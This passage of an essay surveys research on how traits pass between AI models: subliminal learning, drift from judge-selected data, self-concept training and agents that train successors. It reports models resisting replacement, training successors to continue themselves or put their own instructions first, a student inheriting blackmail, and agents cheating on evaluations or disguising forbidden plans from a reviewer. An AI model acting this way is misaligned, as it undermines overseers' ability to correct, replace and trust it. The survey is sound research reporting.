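Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the animal experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They told the teacher that it loved wolves, kept 10,000 of its answers that contained only numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on them. They then asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. Before training, 8.9 percent of the answers mentioned wolves. After training, up to 50.4 percent did with Qwen's standard opening instruction, and up to 97.9 percent did when the opening instruction in both training and testing identified the student as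 ChatGPT.

As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose that one of a model's weights (parameters) affects both the digits it writes and the animals it likes. Training the model to love owls moves this weight from 0 to 1, which slightly changes its digits. Training a student that starts with the weight at 0 to imitate those digits can move its weight toward 1, which makes it love owls too. If the student has a different base model (the model before this extra training), the weight that best reproduces the digits may have no effect on whether it loves owls.

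The same reasoning works for many weights at once. Let δ be the small change in the weights that gives the teacher its trait, and let the matrix *J* record how much each weight affects the output for some input. The teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about *J*δ. A student that starts from the same base and learns by reducing the squared difference takes a first step proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*δ, and

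δ · *J*ᵀ*J*δ = |*J*δ|² ≥ 0.

The student's first training step never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind, and in their experiments traits passed only between models built from very similar base models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. They used small models whose training histories they knew exactly. When teacher and student had the same base, 97 percent of students preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any control student did, and the typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the two bases had different starting weights and were trained on their text in a different order, only 19 percent did, and the typical gain was less than 1 point.

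The preference passed more easily when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than finished text. It then reached the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A successor with an entirely new design could therefore still inherit something from its predecessor, but a closely related one would usually inherit more.

Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. Only 12.9 percent of the student model's answers mentioned wolves when Nief and colleagues left out the standard opening instruction used in its training. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when adjusting all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

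Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the student learns a shift in the teacher's internal activity. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its activity in a particular direction. When they removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference for cats. When they added the shift directly, without the instruction, students did learn the preference. In one model they found four animals, including raccoons and frogs, for which no such shift could produce a preference, and students didn't learn to like those animals either.

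A fondness for cats is simpler to pass on than care for people, which involves noticing what they want, weighing it against other aims and giving something up for it. If no single shift can produce all of that, this route may pass on only a warm manner.

### Habits that survive filtering

Traits can also pass from one model to another in ordinary training, where the text is meaningful. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers that a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave to 10,000 general requests. The student picked up two of the teacher's faults. It doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both faults were much weaker when the answers came from other companies' models. A third fault, a tendency to express distress after repeated criticism, depended little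 on which model was the teacher.

The two Gemini models started from different weights, so a shared base doesn't explain this. The researchers suspect that the student picked up some of its teacher's traits by learning what sort of assistant would give such answers.

They then tried to remove the faults. About 700 of the 10,000 requests had led to answers that mentioned dates. Dropping these requests made almost no difference to the student's confusion about the year, but keeping them and substituting another model's answers removed the confusion. Similarly, dropping about 500 requests that had led to role-play made almost no difference to blackmail, but substituting another model's answers removed it. The teacher's remaining answers apparently contained enough information about it for the student to reproduce the faults, unless the student also saw examples of different behavior.

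This makes it harder for developers to filter out a fault, but it could also help them pass on a virtue. Google DeepMind notes that once a teacher model has a behavior, transferring it to later models becomes easier. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavior of current models will reach future ones by default, because companies train new models on their predecessors' answers and on web text describing how those predecessors behave. It predicts that developers will be able to correct narrow habits that they notice, but will have more trouble changing a model's general attitudes or goals.

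That supports Hanson, since love and friendship are general attitudes. But Forethought warns that the same process could leave future AIs with standards that people wrote for weaker systems with smaller roles, so an AI that governs people might follow rules written for a chatbot. If each generation of AIs developed the next within days, the people in charge would be under great pressure and might keep the old standards just to avoid another decision.

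### When a judge picks the lessons

Models increasingly help select training data as well as write it. In one common arrangement, a model writes several answers to each request, a judge (which can be another AI) keeps the ones it rates highest, and the model trains on those. Repeating this many times can change the model's values, even if nobody intends it to.

In July 2026 a researcher published measurements from loops of this kind, using two small open models that had first learned either to take risky gambles or to write insecure computer code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to each request and the judge kept two. The value in question had a score from 0 to 1, such as the share of answers that chose the gamble. The rule for predicting how far a round will move the value comes from animal breeding:

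change in the value = spread × agreement.

Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the candidate answers. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value, and runs from −1 to 1. Breeders normally include a third factor for how strict the selection is. Here it is close to 1, because the two highest-rated of six answers average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean rating if the judge's ratings follow a bell curve.

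Suppose three of the six answers take the gamble and three play safe. The average and the spread are both 0.5. If the judge favors gambles with an agreement of 0.4, the rule predicts a change of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should gamble 70 percent of the time in the next round. The spread is then about 0.46, and one more round raises the rate to about 88 percent. Once every answer is a gamble, the spread is zero and the rule predicts no further change.

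The product of spread and agreement accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set. A forecast that the model would move to the average of its training answers had a typical error of 0.081 per round, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. Using only first-round measurements, the researcher forecast where a whole run would end with a typical error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change.

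The runs were short, and the forecasts treated the judge's agreement as fixed, although it drifted as the answers changed. In one set of runs that differed only by chance, some models ended up more inclined toward the value and others less. No experiment tested the rule on kindness.

If it does apply there, a judge could remove considerateness from a model without penalizing it directly. Suppose 90 percent of a model's answers are considerate and the judge slightly prefers brisk answers, which are less often considerate, so that its agreement with considerateness is −0.1. The spread is 0.3, so the first round reduces the considerate share only to 87 percent. If the agreement stays the same, fewer than half the answers will be considerate after ten rounds, and none after about 25. The loss would be easy to miss at first, and once no considerate answers were left, someone would have to put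 some back into the set to restore the value. In the gambling experiments, adding answers from the original model to a set that had become uniform did make one value that had stopped changing start to change again.

### Models that choose a successor

In these experiments the models could not choose what they passed on. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) gave models a choice after changing what the models took themselves to be. A model has no obvious boundary, so "I" could refer to its weights, the process running at the moment, its family of past and future versions, its goal or its preferences.

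They trained each of these five ideas into five open models, producing 25 altered models. The training material for each idea was 1,200 short exchanges that stated what the model is, what would make it a different individual and what would end it. In the goal version, for example, the model is whatever outcome it is working toward, and it ends when no system still pursues that outcome. The exchanges contained no wishes or intentions and no judgments about what is good.

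The models nevertheless began to protect what they had learned to call themselves. When a maintainer proposed to replace a model's weights and delete the old ones, models that identified with their weights refused 71 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for untrained models and about 24 percent for models with the other four self-conceptions. But models that identified with their preferences refused to have them replaced 91 percent of the time, less often than untrained models, which refused 97 percent of the time. Hao and Ho describe larger increases over the untrained models than these, but their results for individual models match those figures only if the comparison is with the other trained models.

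Next they told each model about an identical copy running elsewhere. Untrained models almost never regarded the copy as themselves. Models that identified with their weights, goal or preferences did so 70 to 83 percent of the time, and most of them would let the copy replace them. They also became more willing to have copies made, except for Gemma, one of the five models, which became much less willing.

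In the last case, each model read that it would be retired and that it had developed a much more capable successor, which did not yet have any particular goal, preferences or sense of self. The model could train the successor to regard itself as the model's continuation, to put the model's instructions ahead of the operator's, or to take instructions from the operator. The table gives the averages over the five models.

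| What the model identifies with | Continuation of the model | Model's instructions first | Operator's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing it was trained on | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Its running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its family of versions | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

A new model can't have the old model's exact weights or be the same running process, but it can belong to the same family and have the same goal and preferences. The models chose continuation mainly when the successor could in some sense be them. Hao and Ho conclude that a model that has merely learned what it is can develop a wish to propagate itself, even without a goal that copying would serve.

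That would be a second route to the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted, but the evidence for it is mixed. Hao and Ho describe continuation as going against the operator's instructions, but in their scenario the operator leaves the decision to the model and hasn't asked for any of the three options. In another scenario, the models could choose one kind of example to increase in the successor's training data, and 67 to 88 percent of the time they chose the kind that matched their own self-conception. Even models that identified with their running process did this, though no successor could be that process. The models may simply have picked the option that resembled what they had just learned.

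In a further scenario, models chose whether a successor should have its predecessor's preferences or different ones. Untrained models kept their own preferences 98 percent of the time. When they chose for the successor of an unrelated system, they kept that system's preferences 97 percent of the time. This looks more like a general habit of leaving things as they are than attachment to their own values.

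All the choices were hypothetical, and the models picked from a short list of options, none of which mentioned how the successor should treat people. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance, and they didn't test whether the effects would survive further training. The 96 percent result is reassuring about who would control the successor, but that control leaves the successor's values to the operator, and a successor that had taken over from humans would have no operator.

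### What models say about changing themselves

A model that rewrites itself is its own successor, so its attitude to changes to itself matters too. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, a survey from December 2025, covered 22 models from five companies. An attractor here is a state that AIs would tend toward by themselves and return to if pushed away. The survey asked each model to rate, from 1 to 5, how much it would want to have more or less of each of 173 traits, such as honesty, deceptiveness and intelligence. It then compared the answers with the author's own scores for how well aligned each trait was.

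A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 no relationship. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.72 and GPT-5-Mini 0.73, while xAI's Grok 4.1 reached only 0.04, which could be chance. Every model opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking. But when asked repeatedly whether it wanted to be "more scheming", Grok 4.1 gave both the lowest and the highest possible answers.

Part of the pattern comes from the models' preference for positive-sounding words. Correcting for how positive each word sounds made the correlations negative in all the Grok models and reduced them by 31 to 77 percent in the models from other companies. What the models said was also a poor guide to how they behaved. GPT-4o opposed becoming more manipulative or sycophantic, even though users knew it for its flattery.

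The author concluded that AIs tend to be friendly because most companies aim for it, not because they would become friendly by themselves. A commenter objected that xAI may have deliberately trained Grok out of a friendliness it would otherwise have had. The author replied that the tendency toward friendliness can't be very strong if one company could overcome it. Both could be right, and either way a company's decisions can outweigh whatever models absorb from human writing. Musk hopes later versions of Grok will have the kind of regard that children have for their parents, but he can't count on that happening by default.

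The scoring counts "obedient" and "docile" as aligned and "autonomous" as misaligned, so it doesn't measure care. Most models' answers favored becoming more helpful, honest and ethical but were mixed or negative about becoming obedient or submissive. A good parent might give the same answers, and so might an AI that intended to take control of people for what it considered their own good.

### Agents that train other models

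Two groups have let AI agents do the training. The first trial, AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, took place in July 2026. In the AI Village, agents from several companies share a chat and work together on goals the organizers set. The organizers wanted to see what values the agents would put into a leader, so they asked GPT-5.5, two versions of Claude Opus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 to train their own.

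The agents put very little into the leader they designed. GPT-5.5 described it as a manager who would hand out tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed building it from a model so small that it could barely operate the Village's software. None of the agents' training sets ever had more than 89 examples. When the organizers suggested a more capable base, the agents chose a copy of Kimi K2.6 and trained it on 22 examples, which they produced by telling the existing Kimi to act like the leader they wanted. The examples mostly taught the copy to give orders in a style that was meant to be calm, concise and open to consensus.

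The new leader drove the others for 20 hours over five days to build a dashboard of statistics about the Village, using a lot of capital letters and reminding them that there would be no relief. The others could have voted it out, but they praised it until the end.

The models were capable of better ideas. When the organizers put the question to separate copies of them, Gemini recommended empowering people over micromanaging them, and Claude Opus 4.8 listed self-awareness among a leader's qualities. Like Mythos 5, which could identify whom its attack would harm, the agents didn't act on what they knew. They seem to have treated the assignment as something to finish quickly and with little effort. However, this was a single run, and the organizers had asked for a leader, not a being with power over humans. People who had to choose a project manager within a few days might also give little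 thought to love.

Agents do far better when people tell them exactly what to instill. Chen and colleagues had AI agents that found training methods to counter ten known faults in small models. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65 percent on an automated audit for the ten faults. The released Claude Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's training, scored 72 percent.

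So a model can already give a more capable one much of what people want it to have, at least as measured by an audit. But people, not Sonnet 5, decided what to aim for. They chose the ten faults, and the rules excluded any version that became noticeably worse on any of them, more suspicious of tests, or too ready to refuse harmless requests. The team didn't check whether the improvement would last through further training for other skills.

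In the main experiments, a monitor identified 39 of the 1,601 methods that the agents tried on the small models as cheating. In most of these cases the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. They warn that an agent more intent on reward could manipulate the evaluation. An AI that trained its successor to pass an audit for kindness would have the same incentive to cheat, and nobody would be supervising it.

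### From traits to care

Most of these studies measure a trait by what a model says. A student model "loves" owls if it names the owl when asked for its favorite animal, and nobody has checked whether it would give anything up for an owl's sake. Hanson expects AIs to "express and value" what humans do, but a favorite-animal question measures only what a model expresses.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in earlier studies of preferences always favored the thing in question, so those studies can't show whether students acquire the preference or only the concept. A teacher that hated owls might also produce a student preoccupied with owls. Similarly, a teacher that cared about people and one that resented them might both produce students preoccupied with people, but only the first teacher's student would be safe to put in charge.

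*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that training a student model sometimes strengthens a trait similar to the teacher's more than the teacher's own trait. This hardly matters when the trait is a favorite color, but care is similar to deference, flattery and possessiveness. A successor that acquired one of those instead could be very attentive to people without wanting their lives to go well by their own standards.

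Subliminal learning gives some reason to think that a student could inherit real care from its teacher, even though it sees only the teacher's text and a perfect imitator of care would seem to write the same text. Students trained on two sets of numbers that look equally meaningless can end up with different tastes, so a caring model's writing may carry traces that an imitator's lacks. But a teacher with a hidden dislike of people could pass that on in the same way, through text that any reader would find kind.

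Hanson's expectation of inheritance therefore has better support than it had in 2023. Models take after the models that trained them, often without anyone intending it, and Forethought's argument suggests that their broadest attitudes may be the hardest to change. However, bad traits may be inherited as readily as good ones, since a tendency to blackmail passed from one Gemini model to another. Models can inherit human love only if an earlier model has it, and only as long as the selection of training data doesn't work against it.

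A more direct test could start with a model that reliably gives up part of its score to avoid hurting people, even in situations unlike its training. That model would train a successor built on a different base model, under instructions that mentioned only competence. The successor would then train another, and so on for a few dozen generations. If the last model still gave up points to avoid hurting people, Hanson's chain would have held, at least in the laboratory. If it didn't, researchers could test the earlier generations to find where the care was lost.
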